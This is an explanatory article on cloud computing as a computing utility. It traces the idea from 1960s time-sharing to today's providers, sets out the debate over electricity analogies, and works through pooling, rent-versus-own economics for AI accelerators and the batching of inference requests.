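# Cloud computing as a utility: pooling, reliability, ownership and audit of the computation that runs AI

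## What a computing utility is

A computing utility runs computers in central plants and sells their use over a network, by the amount used, to people who don't own such machines. The name comes from a comparison with electricity and the telephone that engineers began making around 1960. Its present form is cloud computing, in which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and rent out the capacity. These companies are called cloud providers, and the processing capacity they rent out is called compute.

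Artificial intelligence now runs largely on machines that its users do not own, and often its developers do not own them either. This gives the old comparison between computing and electricity practical importance. If compute is like electricity, it should hardly matter who supplies it, but otherwise a good deal depends on who owns the machines, who can stop a computation on them and who can check what they computed.

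### From batches to time-sharing

The idea of a computing utility grew out of the scarcity of computers. An IBM 7094, among the biggest and fastest computers of the mid-1960s, cost about $3.5 million (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011, *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*). Organisations could not afford to let such a machine stand idle (Van Vleck, 2025, *Project MAC*), so they usually ran jobs in batches. Programmers punched their programs onto cards and handed them to operators, who used a smaller computer to copy many people's cards onto one tape. The large machine then read the jobs from the tape one at a time, ran each with the whole memory available to it, and wrote the output to a second tape.

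This made better use of the machine than of the programmer's time. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*, McCarthy (1983) recalled that output came back several hours to several days later. Programs seldom work the first time, and each mistake meant another wait. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* that removing one bug usually took several hours, if not a day. The owner of the machine could jump the queue. IBM supplied the computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and kept a shift on it for its own use. IBM's president raced yachts, and Walden and Van Vleck record that operators were to stop whatever was running when a request came in to calculate the handicaps, and do that first.

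John McCarthy, then a professor at MIT, proposed a solution in January 1959. In a memorandum he later put on the web (McCarthy, 1996), he argued that quick response was affordable only if the computer served other customers while one customer was reacting to some output. This method is called time-sharing, and Corbató and colleagues described how it works. A program that stays in memory, the supervisor, lets one user's program run for a short burst. A clock then interrupts it, and the supervisor saves its state and starts the next user's program, serving each user in turn. If every program gets a turn within about a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time, the machine appears to each user to respond to every keystroke. With *n* users active, each gets on average 1/*n* of the machine's speed.

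A person at a keyboard needs very little of the machine. *The MAC System* (Fano, 1964) includes the record of a session in which Fano wrote, corrected and ran a small program to find prime numbers. He sat at the terminal for about an hour and used 1.3 minutes of computer time.

Sharing a machine among programs that might contain any error also required new hardware. The computer had to stop one user's program from writing over another's memory and intercept every attempt by a user's program to operate the tapes or printers directly. Corbató's group had such a system, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), working at MIT by November 1961, with four typewriter terminals. Accounts differ on how many people it served at first. Van Vleck gives four interactive users, Daley remembered three, and the group's 1962 paper describes three people at typewriters and a fourth, absent user whose batch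 jobs filled the gaps. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) reports that CTSS could by then serve about 30 people at once, from some 180 terminals in offices, laboratories and homes, and that it kept their accounts and enforced their quotas automatically.

### McCarthy's lecture and the word "utility"

In 1961 McCarthy said at MIT's centennial celebrations that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes him as saying that each subscriber would pay only for the capacity he used but have access to the programming languages of a very large system, and that some subscribers might sell services to others.

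Fano's summary of the lecture compares computing with electricity and uses the phrase "community utility" for a utility able to supply computer power to each customer "where, when, and in the amount needed". Fano likened the computers of his day to the early steam engine, which produced far more power than any animal but could not deliver it in small amounts to individuals until there was electrical distribution. He thought the analogy covered only the supply of what amounts to a private computer of adjustable size. He put much more weight on the programs and data that users would find in the system and on the chance to work together. His 1967 report supports this view, since users had by then written more than half of the commands that CTSS offered, improving the service for one another in a way that electricity customers do not.

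"Utility" also has a legal sense, which Mann (1959) raised in *Computer Power*, a talk to American managers two years before McCarthy's lecture. Mann pointed out that the law decides which businesses are public utilities, and he listed their traits as large fixed costs, demand that varies by hour and season, and a duty to supply whoever asks. He thought computing shared so many of these traits that it might become a regulated monopoly. Today's cloud providers are utilities in McCarthy's sense, because they meter what they supply, but mostly not in Mann's, because they set their own prices and can choose their customers.

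The engineers who built Multics treated "utility" as a specification. MIT developed the system, the successor to CTSS, with Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric. Corbató and Vyssotsky wrote in *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* that it was to run day and night "in a way similar to telephone or power systems". To achieve this, the engineers used a pool of identical parts. Any processor could take any task, and operators could remove one for repair or add another without changing the users' programs.

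### From time-sharing to the cloud

McCarthy had expected time-sharing to dominate by 1965, but it took far longer. Undergraduates at Stanford, where he had moved, were still using batch processing until 1976. Firms had sold time-sharing by telephone line for two decades when personal computers gave people their own machines and the commercial market collapsed. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2017) describes a complete cycle from boom to bust.

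Fast networks revived the idea of computing at a distance. From 1989 researchers linked supercomputers so that many machines could work on one problem, which became known as grid computing. Grid software never spread far beyond scientists. In 2005 the writer Nicholas Carr forecast that computing would become a utility, as he recalls on his blog Rough Type, and Amazon Web Services opened the following year. By early 2009 Amazon was renting a small virtual computer for 10 cents an hour and could have it running within two to five minutes.

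Those prices come from Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Above the Clouds*, a report by eleven computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, which offers one of the two definitions still in common use. They call a data centre's hardware and software a cloud. When its owner opens it to the general public on a pay-as-you-go basis it is a public cloud, and the service on sale is utility computing. Three things about it were new:

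- Capacity appears to be infinite and arrives on demand, so customers need not plan far ahead.
- Customers make no commitment up front.
- They pay for short periods as needed, such as a processor by the hour, and can let the machines go afterwards.

The group held that all three matter, because each earlier attempt at utility computing had lacked one or two of them. Intel's service of 2000 and 2001, for example, required customers to negotiate a contract and commit to more than an hour at a time.

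The revised version, *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2010), applies the definition to a borderline case, a hosting company that can add machines at four hours' notice. It excludes the company because demand on the internet can surge faster than that. Its example does not quite show this, since the load on Animoto, a video service, doubled every 12 hours for nearly three days, and four hours' notice might just have been enough. The largest AI developers have since presented a harder case, because they reserve much of their compute years ahead under negotiated contracts. By the Berkeley test, a good part of the compute behind AI is therefore held on ordinary long leases, even when a cloud provider supplies it.

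The other definition is the official one that Mell and Grance (2011) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a United States government agency. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* lists five essential characteristics. *On-demand self-service* means a customer can order capacity without dealing with a person at the provider. The provider's control plane carries out the order. This software starts, places, connects and stops customers' workloads, which are the programs they run on rented machines. *Broad network access* means ordinary devices can reach the service over a network. *Resource pooling* means many customers draw on the same equipment, which the provider assigns and reassigns as demand shifts. *Rapid elasticity* means a customer's share can grow and shrink quickly, so supply often appears unlimited. *Measured service* means the provider meters how much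 customers use.

Under the NIST definition, pooling means that customers generally neither know nor control exactly where their programs run, though they may be able to choose a country, state or data centre. In practice they usually choose a region, which is a geographical cluster of the provider's data centres, and often an availability zone, which is a part of the region that the provider has built to fail separately from the other parts.

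### What a customer can buy

Providers sell compute in several layers. The lowest is a whole physical machine. The next is a virtual machine, a share of a physical machine that software presents as a complete computer. Managed services are a layer above that, such as a database that the provider installs, repairs and expands. The newest layer is the answer of an AI model, which a customer's program can request over the network.

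| Product | What the customer controls | What the seller looks after | Usual basis of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Operating system and everything above it | Building, power, network, hardware | Hours or months |
| Virtual machine | Operating system and programs | The same, and the software that divides up the machines | Seconds or hours |
| Managed service | Data, settings, sometimes its own code | The same, and the operating system and the service | Requests, storage or time |
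| Answers from an AI model | The text it sends and a few settings | Everything, including the model | Tokens (words or pieces of words) |

At the higher layers of the cloud, billing shifts from time held to actual use. An idle virtual machine normally costs as much as a busy one, because the customer pays for holding it. Armbrust and colleagues distinguish renting, which means paying for a period whether or not one uses the resource, from true usage-based pricing, which charges only for use. By that distinction, the upper layers are closer to metered electricity than virtual machines are.

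Mell and Grance divide cloud services into three layers. Infrastructure as a service provides physical or virtual machines, platform as a service provides a managed environment for the customer's own applications, and software as a service provides finished applications. The last category includes applications that other programs reach through an interface, so its wording covers AI models offered that way. The boundaries between the layers are not sharp. The Berkeley group avoided such labels in 2009 because its members could not agree on the differences, and Byrne and colleagues left software as a service out of their study of cloud prices because they regarded most of it as software sold by online subscription. A firm can also be both provider and customer, since a company that sells answers from a model often rents the machines that run it.

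### The path of one request

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Training produces the weights from data and, for a leading model, uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both use accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs).

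Suppose someone in Lyon types a question to a chatbot on her own phone, and the AI developer rents its machines from a cloud provider. The AI developer's app encrypts the question and sends it by radio to her telephone company, which passes it to the cloud provider's network, perhaps through other carriers. The question reaches a data centre in one of the provider's regions, perhaps Frankfurt. There a load balancer, a program that spreads requests over many machines, picks a server. The provider owns the server, but it runs the AI developer's program, which checks her account, adds the earlier part of the conversation and the developer's standing instructions, and may screen the question for forbidden uses.

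It then passes the text to a machine with several accelerators. The provider owns these or leases them from another company, and the building may have a third owner. The accelerators' memory holds a copy of the weights, which belong to the AI developer and are probably the most valuable thing in the room. A very large model may need several such machines for one copy. The accelerators process the tokens of the question together and calculate how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The accelerators usually work on other people's questions in the same pass, a practice distantly descended from CTSS, which served its users in turn in short bursts. Each new token travels back to Lyon along the same route, which is why the answer appears a little at a time.

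The control plane started the developer's programs on those machines beforehand and can stop them at any moment, but it is not involved in any of this.

The number of companies that own the parts of this chain varies. Google designs its own accelerators, runs its own data centres and trains its own model, Gemini, so it may handle a question to Gemini alone, from the edge of its network to the chip and back. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from others. Payment follows the same chain. The woman in Lyon pays a flat monthly fee or nothing, the AI developer pays the cloud provider mostly for accelerator time, whether or not it is used, and the cloud provider pays for its electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

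## The argument that computing will be supplied like electricity

Nicholas Carr made the best-known case for computing as a utility in a 2005 article, *The End of Corporate Computing*, and a 2008 book, *The Big Switch*, by comparing it with the history of electricity. By 1902 American companies had built about 50,000 private generating plants, while utilities had 3,600 central stations. Then Samuel Insull, who headed a power company in Chicago, installed much larger generators, metered each customer's use and cut rates for the biggest customers. Between 1907 and 1930 the utilities' share of American electricity production rose from 40% to 80%. Carr expected companies to give up their own data centres as factories had given up their own generators.

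His argument comes to five premises and a conclusion:

- Computing is a general-purpose technology, which means that nearly every industry uses it and builds inventions of its own on top of it.
- A central plant can supply it more cheaply than many private ones.
- It travels cheaply over a network.
- It is the same product whoever supplies it.
- Buyers can depend on the supply.
- Companies will therefore give up their private plants, though this may take decades.

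In 2005, Carr thought some of this was still to come. Power plants with different kinds of current had needed converters to join one grid, and he expected virtualisation, which hides the differences between machines from the programs that run on them, to do the same job for computing. He also thought large companies would keep their own data centres until the new utilities had proved reliable. He was more confident about cost, because corporate data centres were so wasteful. In six of them, with about 1,000 servers in total, most servers were using only 10% to 35% of their processing power.

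The savings from pooling mostly determine whether a central plant is cheaper. Interchangeability, or how easily a customer can swap one provider's machines for another's, determines whether the supplier matters, and reliability determines whether buyers can depend on the supply. The remaining questions, whether use is general and whether transport is cheap, can be answered fairly directly from history and physics.

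### A reply from 2010

Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010), in *Cloud Computing and Electricity*, accepted much of Carr's case, agreeing that computing is a general-purpose technology and that large data centres save money. They noted that one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre but only about 140 in a medium-sized one. They doubted that computing would ever become as simple to buy as electricity, for which no company needs a "Chief Electricity Officer".

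Three of their objections were technical. Computing changes far faster than electricity generation, so it needs skilled people to manage it. Distance causes delay. Renting more machines does not help with every problem, since some calculations cannot be split among many machines and many businesses need databases in which all transactions are consistent with one another. For the point about databases, they relied on the CAP theorem, which they took to mean that a database cannot be both consistent and scalable. That overstates the theorem, which applies when a network failure cuts a database spread over several machines in two. The database must then either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. The theorem sets no limit on size, and cloud providers now sell databases that keep transactions consistent across a great many machines.

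They considered the business objections more serious. Most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from what its users invent around it, so a company that only replaces its own servers with rented ones will gain little. Customers can get locked in to one provider, because programs and data do not move between clouds as easily as current moves between grids. Companies also have to satisfy auditors about how they handle customer data and trade secrets, a requirement that does not apply to the electricity they buy.

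The best evidence Carr's critics gave against his conclusion was Intel, which was reducing its data centres from more than 100 to about 10. 85% of its servers did engineering calculations and ran at 90% of capacity. Such a company has already gained most of the savings from centralising and has little idle capacity that a cloud provider could use better.

### General use, cheap transport and the pace of change

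Neither side disputes that computing is a general-purpose technology, but that isn't enough to show that it will be supplied centrally, as Carr argues. Carr also lists steam power as a general-purpose technology, yet factories ran their own steam engines for generations because shafts and belts could carry power only a short distance. Electricity generation moved to central plants once engineers could transmit power over long distances. The personal computer was also a general-purpose technology, and it moved computing away from central machines.

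Transport therefore matters more, and here computing should do even better than electricity because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out, moving photons through optical fibre costs far less than moving electrons through a power grid. A provider can build beside a hydroelectric dam and send out the results instead of the power. Data centre locations partly fit this argument. According to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* (2026), Oregon and Iowa, which have cheap power and few people, rank directly behind the two largest locations for the biggest operators' data centres. But those two, Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing, together hold 17% of the capacity, and both lie next to a capital city, where networks and customers are dense.

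Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a message to a data centre 1,000 km away and back takes at least 10 milliseconds. Whether this matters depends on the work. The woman in Lyon whose question goes to Frankfurt waits about 6 milliseconds because of the distance, then several seconds for the model. Firms that trade shares by computer put their machines as close to the stock exchange as they can to reduce this delay. Distance can also slow ordinary business software that sends many messages back and forth. A program that sends a database 1,000 queries, each depending on the answer to the one before, waits 10 seconds if the database is 1,000 km away, and well under a second if it is in the same building.

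The other limit is the volume of data. A petabyte, which is a million gigabytes, takes more than nine days to cross a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. It is usually easier to bring programs to the data, so once data is in one place, more programs tend to be run there. Engineers call this data gravity. The premise of cheap transport therefore holds for work that needs a lot of calculation per byte sent and few round trips. Answering questions with an AI model is nearly ideal, since a few kilobytes of text can keep several accelerators busy.

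The objection based on the pace of change is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that the processing power of a $200 iPod would have cost a billion dollars in 1976, and inferred that companies could not leave such a fast-changing technology unmanaged. They were right that buying cloud services still takes expertise. But rapid change is also a reason to rent, because whoever owns a machine bears the loss when it goes out of date. AI hardware has strengthened this reason. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 76% of data centres had no rack, or cabinet of servers, drawing 30 kilowatts or more. AI servers are pushing many racks past that level. The researchers expect AI to move more work to cloud providers, which have the money and scale for such equipment.

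Rapid change may also end a central plant's cost advantage, as it did for the companies that sold time-sharing.

### How time-sharing lost its customers

The time-sharing firms of the 1960s and 1970s, often called bureaus, already ran the business that Carr later predicted. Time magazine reported in the 1960s that computer makers were starting to sell their machines' abilities "much as a utility sells light or gas", with as many as 500 customers on one large computer. *All About Computer Time Sharing Services* (1970), a buyers' guide from Datapro, said that time-sharing attracted customers because they paid mainly for what they used, and that even companies with large computers of their own rented extra capacity for busy periods. Datapro's 1978 guide, *All About Time Sharing and Remote Computing Services*, counted more than 100 firms and described a long boom in revenue. The 1980 edition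 said that remote computing was not "a passing fad".

Four years later, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare, one of the best-known bureaus. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s.

At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), Gary Myers, who had worked at Tymshare, recalled that a personal computer cost about $5,000 in the late 1970s, and that Tymshare's own tests found that it matched time-sharing that cost about $5,000 a month. At those prices, the computer paid for itself in a month. Myers was speaking thirty years later, and early microprocessors were poor at heavy arithmetic, so the comparison probably held for budgets and text but not for engineering.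 Tymshare also had to pay for its network and data centres, and it was spending a growing share of its revenue on sales because customers were getting harder to find.

Those prices resulted from a change in the economics of hardware. Ann Hardy, also of Tymshare, told another session of the workshop that "Grosch's law was repealed". Grosch's law was a rule of thumb that a computer's power grew with the square of its price. A machine that cost ten times as much did a hundred times the work, so ten customers who pooled their money each got ten times the computing they could have bought alone. While the rule held, the biggest computer was always the cheapest per calculation. Mass-produced microprocessors ended that by making small machines cheaper.

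The bureaus lost their business in stages. Departments that only needed to compute locally left first, switching to minicomputers, which were small enough for one department to own. Personal computers took much of the rest, which Nick Rawlings, formerly of the bureau National CSS, attributed to their software. His firm had sold word processing and spreadsheets by the hour, and customers saw no point in paying even five dollars an hour for something they could do on their own desks. Skilled staff had also become easier to hire. INPUT's *Successful RCS Strategies for the Mid-1980s* (1984), a market report for the bureaus' managers, noted that customers were buying small machines for the same reasons they bought remote computing, including low cost and local control.

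In Carr's defence, the networks of the time were very poor. A common modem of the late 1970s carried about 30 characters a second, so filling a screen of 2,000 characters took over a minute. A personal computer could fill it almost at once. But slow lines cannot be the whole explanation. Communication costs had dropped sharply by the end of the 1980s, as the workshop's moderator pointed out, but the bureaus kept declining.

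Some of the trade did survive. Interactive Data Corporation kept its time-sharing system running and used it to sell financial data, which customers could not produce on their own computers, however cheap those became. This case supports Fano's view that shared programs and data would matter more than raw computing power.

### The cloud and the private data centre

Later attempts at central supply did no better at first. MIT Technology Review's *Just Another Online Fad--or the Biggest Revolution Since the Internet?* (2009) lists the network computers of the 1990s among the failures. These were simple machines that relied on a central server to run their software. The cloud has done far better. ServerNews reported in October 2026 that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

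Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) has the best figures on who runs the world's data centres, and CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* (2026) gives the full breakdown. "Hyperscale" companies are the largest cloud and internet firms. In colocation, customers usually put their own machines in a building that someone else runs.

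| Share of world data-centre capacity | 2018 | End of 2025 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale companies | 22% | 48% | 67% |
| Colocation (not hyperscale) | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| Companies' own premises | 56% | 32% | 19% |

At first sight, this resembles Carr's history of electricity, but much faster. The share of capacity outside companies' own premises rose from 44% to 68% in seven years and may reach 81% by 2031, similar to the rise in the utilities' share of electricity from 40% to 80%.

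The resemblance partly results from how the data centres are categorised. Colocation customers often own their machines. The hyperscale share also includes the computers that search, social network and game companies run for their own products. By Carr's standard, a data centre that Meta uses to run Facebook is a private plant. The figures therefore overstate how much computing companies buy from a utility.

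John Dinsdale of Synergy told CRN that private capacity had stayed roughly constant and was now growing a little, because companies are installing AI servers on their own premises. If it was constant from 2018 to 2025, hyperscale capacity nearly quadrupled in those years. Dinsdale expects hyperscale companies to have 14 times as much capacity in 2031 as in 2018. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that private capacity will be about 50% larger in 2031 than in 2018.

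Donnellan and colleagues asked companies where they run their own workloads. In 2026, outside facilities and services had a larger share (46%) than company-owned data centres (44%) for the first time in the survey's history. The rest ran in server rooms and closets. These are rough estimates from 295 respondents, and they count workloads regardless of size. Colocation and the public cloud together accounted for only 31% of workloads, twenty years after Amazon Web Services opened. Companies that keep their own data centres do so mostly because they worry about security, regulation and lock-in, and 68% of respondents named data security as an obstacle to using the cloud, up from 60% in 2024.

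### What decides the outcome

A simple inequality helps to explain why the time-sharing bureaus failed and the cloud succeeded, and why private data centres persist. Let *p* be the cost of a unit of work on a customer's own machine if it were busy all the time, including power and staff, and *P* the same cost for a provider. The customer's machine is in fact busy for a fraction *u* of the time and the provider's for a fraction *U*. The provider can undercut ownership when

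*P*/*U* + *t* + *m* < *p*/*u*

where *t* is the cost of sending the work back and forth, including the cost of delay, and *m* covers the provider's selling costs and profit.

In the 1960s Grosch's law made *P* so much smaller than *p* that customers put up with slow and expensive telephone lines. By the early 1980s *p* had fallen below *P* for everyday work, and *t* and *m* were still high. Most personal computers stood idle for much of the day, but they cost so little that this hardly mattered. After 2006 providers and their customers were buying much the same processors, so the provider's advantage came from keeping its machines busier and needing fewer staff for each one. Fast networks had also brought *t* close to zero for most work.

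Private data centres would disappear only if providers could undercut even a company like Intel, whose *u* was already 0.9, and networks could carry large stores of data as easily as they carry questions and answers. That has not happened. An AI developer that keeps its accelerators busy day and night is in Intel's position and has good reason to own them, provided that it can get the chips and the power, which are both scarce. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that much of the 2028 capacity is also sold, though this excludes EC2, Amazon's standard service for renting virtual machines.

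For the cloud to decline as the bureaus did, *p* would have to fall again as it did around 1980, until a machine on the customer's desk could do the same work for about the price of a month's rent. The software and data would also have to be available on that machine. Many AI models already run on a laptop, but the leading ones are far too large, and most of their developers do not give customers the weights.

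## Pooling: what is saved when many share the same machines

A cloud provider can undercut a customer's own data centre in two ways. It can pay less to buy and run each machine, through economies of scale. It can also keep each machine busier by serving many customers whose demand peaks at different times (statistical multiplexing). People often confuse these savings because the large cloud providers have both, but each can exist without the other. A company that runs 50,000 servers day and night on one steady task has economies of scale but nothing to multiplex. CTSS, MIT's time-sharing system, multiplexed about 30 users on a single computer, without economies of scale.

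### Economies of scale

Armbrust and colleagues used figures from 2006 to compare the costs of a data centre with about 1,000 servers and one with about 50,000. Network capacity cost $95 a month per megabit per second in the smaller centre and $13 in the larger. Storage cost $2.20 a month per gigabyte in the smaller centre and $0.40 in the larger. Microsoft's *The Economics of the Cloud* (2010) reports that the largest buyers also got discounts of up to 30% on hardware. By building where electricity prices were low, they could pay as little as 2.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, when American businesses paid 10.15 cents on average.

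The overall saving is smaller than these ratios suggest, because servers are the largest cost and the discount on them is modest. Microsoft's Corporate Strategy Group estimated in a set of slides that the total cost per server is almost 50% lower in larger data centres. In its breakdown, server hardware makes up about 45% of the cost, buildings and operations 25%, and labour and power 15% each. A 30% discount on hardware would therefore save about 13 percentage points of the total, and the largest savings on labour and power about 24 more. The rest would have to come from buildings and operations. Microsoft was entering the cloud business when it made these estimates, so they are probably generous.

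Cheap power matters less for AI because accelerators cost so much. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator introduced in 2022, uses about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the H100's rental price in late November as $2.95 an hour, so even free electricity would save less than 5%.

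### Statistical multiplexing

Suppose that *n* customers each need a number of machines that varies from hour to hour, with an average of *m* and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of *s*. A careful customer who buys machines alone might keep *m* + 3*s*, enough to cover demand three standard deviations above the average. If every customer does this, together they own *n*(*m* + 3*s*) machines.

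A provider that serves all of them only has to cover their total demand, which averages *nm*. If the customers' demands are independent, the standard deviations do not simply add up, because one customer's busy hour often falls in another's quiet hour. What adds up is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The total has a variance of *ns*² and therefore a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so the provider needs about

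*nm* + 3*s*√*n*

machines. Take 100 customers with *m* = *s* = 10. Alone, each needs 40 machines, or 4,000 in all. Only 1,000 of these are busy on average, which is a utilisation of 25%. The pool needs 1,000 + 3 × 10 × 10 = 1,300 machines, and 77% of them are busy. It does the same work with a third of the equipment.

The pool also runs out less often. Demand cannot fall below zero, so a customer whose demand has a standard deviation as large as its average must have many quiet hours and a few very busy ones. If demand follows an exponential distribution, a common model for this pattern, a customer with 40 machines runs short about one hour in 55. A pool of 1,300 machines serving 100 such customers runs short about one hour in 360. Each customer would need 59 machines to run short that rarely on its own.

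The spare capacity per customer, 3*s*/√*n*, shrinks as the pool grows. Microsoft simulated pools of different sizes and found that a pool of 1,000 servers could run at about 90% of capacity without breaking the provider's promises to customers. The simulation assumed that demand varied only at random and that the provider could move work between machines instantly.

### When demand rises together

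Real customers are not independent. Offices open at the same time of day, and shops are all busiest before Christmas. If the demands of any two customers have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move in step, the standard deviation of the total becomes

*s*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

With *r* = 0.2, a fairly weak correlation, the pool for 100 customers needs about 2,370 machines instead of 1,300. The table gives the number of machines needed and the share that is busy on average for pools of different sizes, again with *m* = *s* = 10.

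| Customers | Each alone | Pooled, independent | Pooled, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 (25%) | 195 (51%) | 259 (39%) |
| 100 | 4,000 (25%) | 1,300 (77%) | 2,370 (42%) |
| 10,000 | 400,000 (25%) | 103,000 (97%) | 234,000 (43%) |

In the last column, the spare capacity per customer never falls below 3*s*√*r*, however many customers join, and a pool of ten already gets most of the possible saving. Beyond that point, the main effect of adding customers is that a fault can affect more of them. A giant provider's advantage over a mid-sized one therefore depends more on how different its customers are than on how many it has.

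Microsoft lists five reasons why demand varies, and pooling deals with some much better than others. Random variation, such as when people check their email, cancels out almost completely. Daily cycles cancel only if the provider mixes time zones, or mixes office software with services that people use in the evening. In an average organisation, peak use can be twice the daily average. Seasonal peaks in an industry range from 1.5 to 10 times average use, so a provider needs customers in many industries. Some work needs mostly processors and some mostly storage, and a provider can put both on the same servers. The last reason is uncertain growth. Microsoft estimated that organisations with up to 1,000 servers of their own bought 30% to 40% more than a public cloud would need, because they had to order long before they knew their demand.

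When demand follows a daily cycle, renting can shift the cost of idle machines from the customer to the provider. Armbrust and colleagues described a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. Its owner would have to buy 500, so renting by the hour saves money as long as the hourly price is less than 1.7 times the hourly cost of owning a server. But if all the provider's other customers also peak at noon, the provider must own the machines that sit idle at other times, and will have to charge for them.

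### Renting or owning

Let *c* be what a machine costs its owner per hour, whether or not it is working, and *R* the rental price per hour. A customer who needs the machine for a share *f* of the hours pays *fR* per hour on average to rent it and *c* to own it. Renting is therefore cheaper when

*f* < *c*/*R*

This is the earlier comparison between a provider and a private data centre, seen from the customer's side, because *R* already includes the provider's idle time and profit.

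GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out accelerators, puts the price of a server with eight H100s at $200,000 to $320,000. The middle of that range is $32,500 per accelerator, or 93 cents an hour over four years. Power, space, networking, repairs, staff and interest might add 70 cents an hour, though this varies a lot between owners. That makes *c* about $1.63. At the rental price of $2.95, renting is cheaper if the accelerator is needed less than 55% of the time, or about 93 hours a week. This threshold is 48% for the cheapest servers in the range and 62% for the most expensive. For a mid-range server that lasts only three years, it is 66%.

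The threshold depends even more on where one rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, well above what customers of smaller AI clouds were paying. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance, at $5.97 per H100. The threshold is 46% at $3.53 and 27% at $5.97.

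The case for buying rather than renting is even stronger for newer chips, at least in theory. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) quotes a 2024 price of $30,000 to $40,000 for chips of that generation. Anyone who could still buy at that price would recover it in four to six months of continuous use. But the chips are hard to get. GMI Cloud reports waits of 6 to 12 months even for the older H100.

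A customer with many machines should apply the rule to each one separately. In the example with 500 servers at noon and 100 at midnight, the first 100 are busy all day and the last one for only a few minutes. If demand rises and falls steadily between those levels and the threshold is 50%, the cheapest plan is to own 300 servers and rent the rest when needed. GMI Cloud advises buying only for sustained work of more than 10,000 accelerator-hours a month over several years, but the decision also depends on how many accelerators share those hours. Owning makes sense if the 10,000 hours keep 14 accelerators busy all the time, but it is wasteful if they are spread across 100 accelerators that are each busy 14% of the time.

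The rule also assumes that customers pay only for the hours they use, but most large rentals do not work that way. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A customer who signs such a contract pays for idle hours too, so *f* drops out and only *c* and *R* matter. At $1.70, the contract cost a few cents an hour more than owning and committed the customer for one year instead of four, which was a bargain for anyone who expected better chips soon. At $2.35, the same contract cost 44% more than owning.

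### How one accelerator serves many people

Training a leading model gains little from pooling. A training run keeps its accelerators busy for weeks, so *s* is close to zero and both formulas give *nm* machines. The best evidence from practice is *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers six months of records from 2025 for 155,410 accelerators that 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba share. Training kept its accelerators busy around the clock, while the load from answering users' requests rose and fell with the time of day. The records leave out the training of the largest models, which usually runs on its own clusters and is probably steadier still.

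Large training runs are also hard to fit onto the machines that other work leaves idle. The accelerators in a run have to exchange results constantly, so they should be close together on the network. At Alibaba, enough A100s (an older Nvidia chip) were idle to run eight more jobs of 128 accelerators each, but no such job would fit if all its accelerators had to be on the same network switch.

Inference has more to gain, because requests arrive irregularly and because of a technique called batching. To produce one token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from its memory and do a small calculation with each. Reading is much slower than calculating. Nvidia's H20, according to Li and colleagues, has 96 gigabytes of memory, reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and does 148 trillion operations a second. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each fills 60 gigabytes, so reading it takes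 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about 60 billion operations and takes 0.4 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 97% of the time.

If 32 people are waiting for answers, the accelerator can read each weight once and use it for all 32. Reading the weights still takes 15 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 13, mostly during the reading. The accelerator also stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in each conversation, known as the key-value cache, and reads them again for each new token. For a model of this size, the cache for a conversation of 4,000 tokens can take up about a gigabyte, so reading 32 of them adds 8 milliseconds. The accelerator then needs about 23 milliseconds to produce 32 tokens, compared with 15 for one. Users hardly notice the delay, and each token costs about a twentieth as much.

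Memory limits how many conversations an accelerator can handle at once. After the weights are loaded, the H20 has 36 gigabytes left, enough for 36 such conversations. *ENOVA* (2024), a system for running language models on shared accelerators, allocates memory according to how many requests should run at once, since too little makes the service worse and any excess is wasted.

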